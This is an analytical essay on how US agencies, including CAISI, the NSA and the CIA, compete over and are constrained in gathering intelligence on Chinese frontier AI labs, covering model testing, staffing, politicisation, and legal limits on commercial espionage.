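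Commerce already had CAISI, which would test companies' models before release under new agreements that NIST announced in May. NIST described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's previous director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had been forced out after four days. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that an announcement about the testing also soon disappeared from NIST's website.

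National security officials wanted a bigger role for the intelligence agencies. One person called their contest with the Commerce Department a "knife fight," according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. The Next Web identified a third faction, made up of pro-industry aides.

Commerce and the intelligence agencies both had a reasonable case. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends military ones, so its staff know what a dangerous attack looks like and can use secret examples in tests. Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. But Commerce's CAISI had agreements with the companies and experience testing their models. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, according to Horizon.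 A company might well hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency that could use it for spying, especially if it had customers abroad.

President Trump put off signing an executive order on AI in May. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped persuade him to wait. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the testers must consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

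The final text still favoured the security agencies. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for companies to submit models. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the most capable group. Commerce, through NIST, has a say in designing both the test and the scheme, but the order doesn't list it among those the director consults about a particular model.

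In June, the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed. Senator Ted Budd raised the reported pause in a letter. But by late July CAISI and its British counterpart had published their test of Kimi K3, so either the pause had ended or it didn't apply to every foreign model.

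Another part of Commerce could still affect the NSA's work. On 12 June the export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA had been testing versions of Mythos partly to see how well they found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

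The White House declared the voluntary testing scheme final on 3 August, the first working day after the deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) found that it hadn't released the document or a starting date. Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said his agency wanted access to "all the models", but he didn't name any company that had submitted one.

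By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and was still part of NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the center had just helped the company Scale AI produce a 600-question test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry. Commerce had therefore kept a testing body, but with less authority over the most capable models than the department had sought.

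Part of the argument has since moved to Clayton's White House task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the government's personnel director among the members, and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President Vance and Bessent. None of them works for Commerce, though the task force may have other members. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that on 15 October the task force commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. The task force's charter gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027.

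In December the task force's leaders and AI companies agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the underlying accord is nonbinding. The auditors could take over some of the checking that Commerce and the NSA both wanted to do, but they will have no reason to examine Chinese labs.

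### The link to foreign labs

The June executive order doesn't require anyone to report on foreign AI. Its voluntary scheme is unlikely to help much either, because a Chinese company has no good reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. In August the White House also told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, which leading Chinese labs often release.

The classified test could be more useful. Once the NSA has a secret measure of hacking ability, its staff can download a Chinese model and test it without anyone's permission. Officials could use the results to judge the danger to American networks, but outsiders couldn't check them. If the NSA's tests replaced CAISI's, banks and allied governments would lose a public estimate of how close Chinese models were to American ones.

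The dispute is weaker evidence about how agencies treat reporting on foreign labs. Both sides wanted to examine American models because the work offered early access to powerful tools and a part in a policy that the president was following closely. Studying DeepSeek's failed training runs offers much less of either, and press accounts haven't described agencies fighting over it. Agencies may be cooperating on it in secret, or none of them may want the work enough to fight for it. The dispute does show that when two departments claim the same AI job, the White House can take months to choose between them, and one can still disrupt the other's work afterwards.

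### Who should read what the labs publish

Analysts can answer many questions about foreign labs from papers, job advertisements and model weights, but several agencies have a claim to that work. The CIA has the oldest claim, through a government service that began monitoring foreign radio broadcasts in 1941 and later became part of the agency. The service's successor, the Open Source Enterprise, is still at the CIA. The CIA director has also been the intelligence community's functional manager for open-source intelligence. The DIA coordinates the military's open-source work, and other parts of the community have their own teams.

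Critics of this arrangement argue that an agency whose main business is stealing secrets will treat public material as second best. Its defenders reply that people who read public material should work close to the case officers and analysts who use it. Both arguments apply to AI. Case officers need help from people who have read a lab's papers. Those readers don't have to work for the CIA, but they need to be able to talk to the case officers, which is hard without a clearance.

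Separate teams also tend to buy the same data twice. Two agencies might each pay for the same Chinese company records or shipping data under licences that forbid sharing. ODNI and the CIA made better coordination of such purchases a goal of their joint open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026. The strategy could reduce this waste, but it didn't settle which team should follow AI labs.

The preference for secret sources is partly sensible. Chinese companies can exaggerate in public, and officials, who can read the news themselves, expect something more from an intelligence agency. But the preference also has causes unrelated to accuracy. An agency can offer secrets that a university can't, and a stolen document is easier to present as an achievement than a careful reading of a free one. Many analysts also work on secure networks separate from the internet, where they can't simply download a new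 model and try it. An analyst who noticed DeepSeek's V2 paper in 2024 would have had to persuade a manager that a document anyone could read deserved senior officials' attention.

CAISI avoids this problem because it works mostly with public models. But the DNI can't task it the way he can task an intelligence agency. If Clayton wanted CAISI to test a little-known Chinese model, he would have to ask Commerce. His White House job might make Commerce more likely to agree, but the next DNI wouldn't automatically have that influence.

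### When two agencies should do the same work

Overlap can catch mistakes that a single agency would miss. In 2001 CIA analysts concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Energy Department experts, who knew centrifuges well, correctly thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. If only the CIA had been allowed to study the subject, the joint intelligence estimate of October 2002 would have contained no technical dissent.

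But most agencies sided with the CIA, and the United States invaded Iraq the next year. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was expected to have expertise on rockets, had wrongly judged the tubes unsuitable for them. A second opinion therefore helps only if it comes from people who know the subject and if officials take it seriously. For foreign AI, this is a reason to have Energy's computing experts check any important claim about how a lab trained its models.

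Agencies can also study the same evidence and disagree, leaving officials without an answer. By June 2023, the FBI and the Energy Department thought COVID-19 had probably come from a laboratory accident in China, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection from an animal, and the CIA was undecided. The split fairly reflected weak evidence, but an official who gets a similar split on Moonshot's chips can choose the view that suits an existing policy.

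The strongest argument against overlap on foreign AI is the shortage of specialists. If the government could find ten people who knew Chinese and understood how large models are trained, dividing them among five agencies would leave each with two, and perhaps no agency could cover both chips and algorithms. Overlapping collection can also be dangerous, because if the CIA and a military agency approached the same engineer at a lab without telling each other, Chinese security officers would be more likely to notice.

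Independent checks therefore make sense only for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as whether a lab trained a model on smuggled chips. One agency can handle simpler tasks, such as counting a lab's published papers. For the serious questions, analysts at two agencies should see the same raw reports and reach a view before reading each other's drafts. If both agencies rely on the same engineer for their conclusion, their agreement is not additional evidence for it.

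## Competing pressures inside each agency

Even if the White House gave a single agency clear responsibility for Chinese AI labs, its managers would still have to take people off other work. In May 2025, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis called China the agency's top priority and emphasized helping American companies keep their lead in fields such as AI and chips, according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). He added that Russia, Iran and North Korea would remain targets. Officers could not tell from these remarks which work to drop.

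### Wars and crises claim collectors first

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to Defense One, Ellis later said that the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence had built a "flawless intelligence picture" for the operation. The centre breaks into foreign computer networks, sometimes by recruiting an insider or sending an officer close enough to get access. The CIA would need the same skills to read a Chinese lab's internal messages.

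Three months earlier, CIA Director John Ratcliffe had made the centre a "mission center", whose leaders report directly to him and have priority for staff and money, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*. The change would help if he directed the centre at Chinese labs, but it also makes the centre more useful to a White House planning a raid. Ratcliffe had already created a separate hub for the fight against drug cartels.

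The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, eight months after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. By August the war had drawn key American resources away from Asia, according to *War between U.S. and Iran shifts key resources away from Asia* (Feng and Pfeiffer, 2026). Agencies don't announce where they assign their officers, so outsiders can't tell how many moved from work on China to work on Iran. But a manager would have an obvious reason to move them, because American troops may die that night if the agency misses preparations for an Iranian missile attack, while hardly anyone will notice for months if it misses Moonshot's training schedule. The demand also lasted, as the administration was still considering new strikes in early November, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026).

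Moving collectors to another subject for six months can set their original work back by more than six months. A hacker inside a lab's network has to maintain that access, because the lab may replace a server or change its passwords. A source who risks prison to meet a case officer may give up after two cancelled meetings. Over a longer period, an agency may stop hiring for the neglected subject. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, H.R. McMaster, who was national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

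Congress adds to the competition. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would require the DNI to maintain intelligence support for Ukraine for the rest of its war with Russia, and to set up a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If the bill passes, managers will have a legal reason to protect the people working on these subjects. The bill's export assessments would create demand for analysis of foreign AI but wouldn't reserve any collectors for it. In the committee's report, Senator Michael Bennet warned against giving intelligence officers missions that other departments might do better. His warning is a reason to leave the testing of published AI models to CAISI.

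### Why the daily briefing favours short items

Analysts have an incentive to write short news items instead of long technical studies. An analyst and her manager get credit when her article appears in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short secret articles for the president and a few senior officials. She can write three paragraphs about a lab's new release date in a day. A study of how the lab trained its last model might take her four months, and she might conclude only that the company's account was plausible. The study could be very useful to someone drafting chip rules, but it would make a dull item for the president.

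Short items can also mislead. In 2005 a presidential commission on the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons found that the daily briefs had been, if anything, more alarmist than the longer joint estimate. Their repeated headlines made very few sources seem like many. The same could easily happen with AI. Analysts could write three items from one leaked contract for Nvidia servers, covering the contract, the supplier and the lab's denial. A busy reader might remember three reports that the lab was training on banned chips, although none of them had established what the servers were for.

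A short article works well for some facts about AI, such as a release date, but badly for estimates, because an editor short of space will probably cut the assumptions and the margin of error first. The commission proposed a unit at the National Intelligence Council whose analysts would be free of daily requests. Recent cuts at ODNI have left the council with fewer people to spare for such work.

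### AI experts are wanted for other work

The few employees who understand how labs build large models also have to help their agencies use AI. By May 2026 the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials cited in a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already moving $800 million from other uses to get computing power sooner.

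The CIA and the NSA couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified material because their classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. These chips need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, so the companies that run the networks would have to build suitable data centres first.

The $9 billion equals about 11% of the $81.9 billion that the administration requested for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027, although agencies might spread the spending over several years. It would pay for a team of 50 specialists on Chinese AI, costing $20 million a year, for 450 years. That comparison is a little unfair, because agencies can buy chips more easily than they can find 50 such people, and the chips could also help them report on foreign labs. Officials told The New York Times that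 AI was particularly good at finding intercepts that people had overlooked. But engineers have to choose the models, test them and connect them to secret databases before analysts can use them to search for messages about Moonshot.

Managers also push employees to use AI, but they don't publicly push them to study foreign labs in the same way. In July 2025 Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that anyone who didn't use AI models in daily work was "not going to be successful at CIA". The agency had more than 300 AI projects that year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). An engineer seeking promotion can show that a new tool saved translators a thousand hours, but it is harder to get credit for correcting a colleague's misunderstanding of a Chinese technical paper.

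Protecting American labs takes up the same experts' time. At the July hearing where McMaster spoke, former officials urged the intelligence agencies to put more resources into protecting AI companies from spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, argued that China's main spy service would now be looking at companies that build frontier models. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, called for much tougher action against chip smuggling, which would require intelligence on what Chinese labs were buying. But the main demand at the hearing was for more counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies.

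In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published their warning about distillation. They listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had copied from and 18 that Moonshot had used. They described how the companies sent requests through resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched routes when an American lab blocked them. They advised American labs to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect copying. Preparing the warning must have occupied some of the agencies' AI experts.

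The Senate bill includes a longer-term remedy, a fellowship that would let intelligence employees work at technology companies and then return. Agencies would have to do without those people in the meantime, and the companies would have a chance to hire them.

### Cuts and dismissals since 2025

The administration was reducing the larger agencies while ODNI was shrinking, so they were less likely to have spare staff to absorb some of this work. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 posts at the CIA over several years, and thousands more at the NSA and other agencies. Agencies don't publish staff numbers by subject, so the effect on coverage of Chinese AI is unknown. Cuts made through early retirement and unfilled vacancies depend on who happens to leave, so an agency could lose its only specialist in AI chips without anyone deciding that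 the subject mattered less.

The administration also dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, and his deputy, Wendy Noble, in April 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the reason was unclear, though the activist Laura Loomer, who had met Trump that week, accused both of disloyalty without offering evidence. A new or acting director has less standing to insist on continuing a slow project on foreign labs during a crisis.

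That August, DNI Tulsi Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist. His is the best-documented loss of an AI expert. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then the agency's acting director, asked her to let Nguyen keep his clearance, and she refused, according to a New York Times report relayed by WMAL (2025). Former officials told Barnes and Haberman that losing Nguyen could set back the government's development of key technologies.

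Gabbard said that she had acted on the president's direction and that the people on the list had politicised or leaked intelligence. Nguyen had worked for the DNI when US agencies assessed Russian interference in the 2016 election, and Trump's supporters regard those assessments as biased. According to House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025), her memo accused the 37 of "some or all" of several offences, so it didn't establish what Nguyen had done. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the list "seemingly random" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard's Abuse and Politicization*, 2025). Nguyen had been working on the NSA's own AI projects, so his departure may have hurt those more than reporting on China. But an agency short of people with his skills can't easily replace him in either role.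 By May 2026 he was at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, commenting publicly on the agencies' lack of chips.

The CIA also closed an office that could have led work on the subject. When Ratcliffe promoted the cyber centre in October 2025, he broke up the technology centre that William Burns had created in 2021 and moved its work to other offices. Part of the old centre's job, according to The Record, was finding technologies for the CIA's own use. The centre's former staff may still be following Chinese labs from other offices. But China specialists now have no technology centre of equal rank to share the subject with, and a question about how a lab trains its models may go to an office with more urgent work.

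### Experts who can't read the reports

Many of the people best able to interpret a secret report on a Chinese lab work outside the government. To read it, they need a security clearance and often permission to see reports from that source, which officials call being "read in". Agencies normally grant clearances only to US citizens, and having relatives in China can prolong or end the background investigation. Someone who trained at a Chinese university and now builds models in California might understand a lab's internal messages better than anyone at the CIA but have almost no chance of seeing them.

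Even cleared officials run into these barriers. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains in its August report that "siloes" between secret military and intelligence programmes in space impede its own oversight. It values one-time read-ins, which let a person see specific material without lasting access, and recommends them, or faster clearances, for leading AI companies and researchers. But the strategy it requests is mainly meant to help those companies notice foreign spies and copying. The committee doesn't ask agencies to bring in researchers to check an analysis of DeepSeek.

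Agencies have good reasons to be cautious about showing intelligence to outside researchers. A researcher at OpenAI works for one of Moonshot's competitors and could use what she read. She might also accidentally reveal a detail that only one engineer in Beijing could have passed on, which could identify that engineer as the source.

Analysts can sometimes get outside help by leaving the source out of the question. They might ask an engineer whether 4,000 H800 chips could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in a month. The engineer can work out that they could without knowing who counted the chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main stage of training, which comes to about 28 days on 4,000 chips. This approach works less well for a rare technique or an unreleased model, because the question itself could reveal what the agency had learned.

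### Who wants which answer

Findings about Chinese AI bear on decisions worth billions of dollars. If analysts concluded that a lab had trained its best model on smuggled Nvidia chips, supporters of export controls could argue that the chips matter and that the government should catch more smugglers. Nvidia, whose chief executive has called the controls a failure, could cite the same finding as evidence that they don't work. If analysts found that the lab had used Huawei's chips instead, Nvidia could say that the controls had created a competitor.

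The size of the gap is just as useful in arguments about regulation. American labs that oppose new rules can cite a two-month gap as a reason not to slow down, while people who want stricter safety rules can cite a one-year gap as evidence that there is time to adopt them.

The claim that Chinese labs depend on copying makes China look both threatening and backward, which suits officials who want bigger budgets and those defending current policy. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told Congress that China's ambitions "outstrip its abilities", so it must increasingly compete by illegitimate means (Mahmood (2026)). A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that foreign copies couldn't match the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale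 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalties for the companies responsible. American AI companies also have a commercial interest in this view.

NSA, CISA and FBI went furthest, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and they may be right. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the copying, which they put at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Copying on that scale could matter a lot, even though ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Labs use copied answers mostly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference,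 and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples. Measuring the effect would require knowing how well the models performed without the copied material, and the agencies published no such comparison.

The warning also contains mistakes that a specialist should have caught. The three agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied from the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but Anthropic didn't release one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until late September 2025. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the dates still don't fit. They also listed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as separate models that Moonshot copied, although these are two names for the same model. The errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that nobody with enough knowledge of the models, or enough time, checked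 the final text.

There is no public evidence that anyone told these analysts what to conclude. But analysts can adjust their wording without being told to if they have seen what happened to colleagues. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council found that Maduro's government was probably not directing a Venezuelan gang's operations in the United States. Trump had cited such direction as a reason to deport Venezuelans under a wartime law. The New York Times reported that Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for a rewrite so that the assessment couldn't be used against her or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

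Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The administration argued that analysts had for years presented their opposition to Trump as neutral judgement, and that a director is entitled to senior staff she trusts. The gang assessment was not unanimous either, since the FBI partly disagreed. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, demanded evidence and warned that without it employees would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. RUSI's *The War on American Intelligence* called the wider dismissals and clearance revocations a "purge".

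An analyst of Chinese AI could face a similar choice. The administration has eased some restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Buchanan criticised at the July hearing. A finding that legally sold chips had helped a Chinese lab catch up would embarrass the White House. The analyst might not suppress the finding, but could write that the chips' effect was "difficult to isolate", which would be true and would not cause alarm. Clayton's two jobs make this more awkward, because he is responsible for the agencies' objectivity and, as DiMolfetta reported, also leads discussions of technology and economic policy. Nothing public suggests that he has pressed analysts to change a finding.

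Joint papers could expose such softening, because analysts at another agency would see the draft. But in 2025 the CIA stopped writing assessments jointly with the National Intelligence Council, according to Banco and Landay. A US intelligence official told them that the CIA had recently resumed joint writing for some papers.

The record on Iran is more encouraging. Before the 2026 war, Ratcliffe reportedly called plans to change the Iranian regime "farcical", according to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*. In June he told Trump that the evidence raised serious doubts about whether Iran would make the nuclear concessions the president wanted, according to three sources cited in Axios' *CIA director doubts Iran's intentions on deal, sources say* (2026). Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* concludes from the public record that the agencies did not simply affirm what the president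 preferred. But Ratcliffe is close to Trump, so he could deliver bad news more safely than a mid-level analyst with an unwelcome finding about chip sales.

### What it means that technology reporting doubled

The best public evidence that an agency has overcome these pressures is a speech on 9 April 2026, in which Ellis said the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, partly to follow how China and other adversaries were using advanced AI. A large agency can't double its output on a subject unless some managers move people to it or push existing sources harder.

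Ellis spoke two months before Trump signed NSPM-11, so that order can't explain the increase. He had named technology competition with China as the CIA's top priority in May 2025, before the AI Action Plan appeared. The CIA's own leaders may therefore have done more to shift its work than either document, although the White House could also have instructed them privately.

The figure covers much more than foreign labs. Defense One describes these reports as focusing on technology use abroad, with subjects such as semiconductors, cloud computing, infrastructure and cybersecurity. If the CIA had been producing 400 technology reports a year, 20 of them on frontier labs, it could have doubled the total by adding 400 on telephone networks and chip factories and none on labs. The starting point was probably low too. Ellis had acknowledged in July 2025 that the intelligence agencies had historically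 not watched technological and economic targets well enough.

Like ODNI's tallies of reports by subject, the figure also doesn't measure quality. An agency can raise its count by splitting one source's account into four reports, or by using AI to write faster. In the same speech, Ellis said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that he expected AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft their judgements.

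Forecasts would be a better test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months after Ellis spoke. If CIA analysts had made written forecasts of the model's release date and performance in April, their managers could have checked them against the actual date and the public test results in July.

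## Legal limits on spying on companies and on sharing the results

CIA analysts need information from inside Moonshot, a private company, to forecast its next release. American agencies have long watched foreign firms that build missiles or move money for terrorists, but officials wrote most of the rules on secret collection with governments and armed groups in mind. An agency has to do more to explain how intercepted messages bear on national security when they belong to an engineer whose employer sells a chatbot to the public than when they belong to a Chinese general.

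Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, illustrates the difference. It governs signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic data, and lists 12 objectives that can justify it. The first is to understand the abilities and plans of foreign governments and armies, and of organisations that act for them or that they control. This clearly covers a Chinese army laboratory, but it covers Moonshot only if analysts can show that the company works for the state or that the state controls it. Otherwise they need another objective, such as protecting against cyber threats. Before the DNI sends the national ranking of priorities to the president, ODNI's civil liberties officer must assess whether each priority, including any on foreign frontier AI, serves a listed objective.

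Agencies can usually find a proper reason to investigate a lab, because hacking, military use and smuggled chips all count. But a reason to investigate a lab's chips doesn't automatically justify collecting information about its prices or its plans for a new app.

### The ban on spying for commercial advantage

US agencies may study foreign economies. A 1995 CIA handbook quoted in *Economic Intelligence in the Post-Cold War Era* defines economic intelligence as covering "foreign economic resources, activities, and policies". But US policy forbids them from collecting a foreign company's secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage.

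The policy long predates the documents that now contain it. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by former CIA deputy director David Cohen, recounts the policy's history and argues for ending it. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit carmakers, which were losing ground to Japan, but the president's intelligence advisory board called the idea "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, CIA director under President Carter, raised the idea again, and his own officers resisted. In the early 1990s a case officer told CIA director Robert Gates, "I'm prepared to give my life for my country", though not for a company. A nonpartisan commission strongly endorsed the ban in 1996.

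Some of the documents that Edward Snowden began leaking in June 2013 suggested that the NSA had spied on foreign businesses. In January 2014, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, which let agencies collect foreign companies' confidential information only to protect the security of the United States or its allies, not to seek a commercial advantage. Under the directive, identifying sanctions violations, or a government's control over a company, didn't count as seeking a commercial advantage.

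In 2022, Biden repeated the ban in Executive Order 14086 and revoked most of Obama's directive on the same day, so the order is now the main written source of the rule. In 2023, the European Commission relied on the order's safeguards in making it easier for companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. If President Trump revoked the whole order to free the CIA from the ban, he could disrupt those transfers, but he could instead amend only the sentence on trade secrets.

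A president can do this without Congress, because the ban is presidential policy. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime but exempted lawful activity by US government bodies. The written ban also has gaps. The directive and the order both deal with signals intelligence, so neither applies to a CIA source who photographs a document at DeepSeek. For human sources, the agencies rely on the older and less precise general policy. The order also restricts an agency's reasons for collecting a trade secret, but it doesn't clearly settle what the agency may do with one collected for a permitted reason.

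### What agencies may still do

TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) notes that the CIA has for decades collected intelligence on other countries' technical progress and their evasion of US sanctions. Most questions officials ask about foreign AI concern one of these two subjects. For example, an estimate of how far DeepSeek trails OpenAI is about China's technical progress, even if it draws on DeepSeek's private test results.

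Suppose the Commerce Department wants to know whether Moonshot is training a model in Thailand on chips that US rules bar it from having. The NSA intercepts the rental contract, which gives the server layout and hourly price. Both are commercial secrets, but the NSA may collect them because it is looking for a breach of export controls. It can send its report to Commerce, and it can include the price if, for example, the price is unusually low and suggests that the Chinese government is subsidizing the rental.

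Suppose an American lab is spending too much on training and asks the government for help. An agency then tells the NSA to get DeepSeek's unpublished training recipe, such as its mix of data and the sequence in which the model sees it, so that the lab can cut its costs. The order forbids this. If the agency could justify the request by arguing that a stronger American AI industry makes the country safer, the ban would forbid almost nothing.

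The case is harder if the NSA finds the recipe attached to the rental contract. Analysts can use it to estimate how quickly DeepSeek will improve. Giving it to an American lab would defeat the purpose of the ban, but the agency could point out that it collected the file to investigate smuggling. It could also collect more than the investigation needed, knowing that a company would want the rest. The test depends on the agency's motive, which is difficult for outsiders to check.

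During the Cold War, the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to US defence contractors, which used them to design better aircraft and missiles. *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, an article on the CIA's website, defends this kind of sharing on the grounds that the contractor already has its contract, and therefore its profit, and uses the intelligence for a national security project. That reasoning fits AI labs badly because an AI company, unlike a maker of fighter aircraft, can sell much the same product to the Pentagon and to millions of private customers. A stolen method that improved the company's model would help it make both kinds of sales.

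### Americans' information in a foreign lab's files

Separate rules protect "US persons", the legal term for American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live. The term also covers companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them. Under Executive Order 12333, agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. These protections grew out of the 1970s, when congressional investigators found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and the NSA had monitored antiwar activists.

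A Chinese AI lab has many more American connections than a missile base does. Some of DeepSeek's authors have spent time in the United States. A Chinese citizen working as an engineer in Beijing counts as a US person if they hold a US green card, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in California normally counts as one too. An agency normally needs an order from a special court to intercept the messages of a particular person inside the United States, whatever their nationality.

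The most awkward cases involve Chinese labs that rent servers from American cloud companies. A lab's data may then be in Virginia, where US authorities can reach it more easily than in Hangzhou. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapses unless Congress renews it, lets the government require American providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. But the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits a cloud company from handing over its customer's files without a legal order.

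The NSA may also intercept an email between the lab and the cloud company while targeting the lab. It can keep the email for its intelligence value, but it would usually replace the American company's name in its report with a phrase such as "a US company". That name is what a Commerce official who wants to stop the rental needs most. The official can request the name from the NSA and explain why Commerce needs it, but this adds a step to a process that may already have taken months.

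Labs also publish models and code on American websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Agencies can read public material, and an analyst who downloads DeepSeek's weights faces little legal risk. If the analyst copied every discussion of the model, the agency would also hold the names and comments of thousands of Americans with no connection to DeepSeek. Lawyers might let the agency keep the technical discussion if it removed names it didn't need, but an analyst in a hurry might decide not to collect the discussions at all.

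### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

In September 2026 CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis spoke more openly than usual about spying on companies, saying the United States had widened its espionage against China. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that because the two countries compete economically, information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence for the CIA. Collecting that information doesn't by itself break the ban, because the CIA may study those companies to inform the government. Ellis didn't mention giving the results to American firms, according to Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026).

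On 8 December The Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing "some top-secret intelligence and analysis" with American AI companies to help them keep their lead over China, according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The Post wrote that the briefings on China's AI work "appear to break with" the policy against passing foreign trade secrets to American companies for a competitive advantage.

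One current official with direct knowledge and two former officials who had heard about the new policy in briefings confirmed the sharing. One of the former officials said that the CIA had set up a new unit to run it. The current official and a former one said the information went to the main American developers of large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The current official also said that the government had notified Congress.

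The Post couldn't confirm which of these companies take part or how detailed the information is. The companies declined to comment or didn't respond. The CIA declined to comment or to explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order.

The public doesn't know enough about what the CIA is telling companies to judge whether it has broken with the policy. US agencies already warn companies about hackers who want their technology, often without revealing how they know. The current official told the Post that it was debatable whether such warnings give firms an edge. A briefing on which American models Chinese spies are trying to steal would fit this practice and help protect American labs. A general statement that Chinese labs were struggling to train models on Huawei's chips would help an American company plan, but it might not reveal any one firm's secret. DeepSeek's training recipe would be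 a trade secret by any definition.

It is also unclear what legal authority the CIA is using. It may argue that it collected the information for national security and is only now sharing it. If the information came from human sources, the agency could add that the 2022 order doesn't apply. NSPM-11's call for partnerships with AI companies might give it some support. Trump may also have secretly set the ban aside. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed Justice Department advice that a president can depart from an executive order without publicly amending it, so the public text of the order may no longer show what the CIA is allowed to do.

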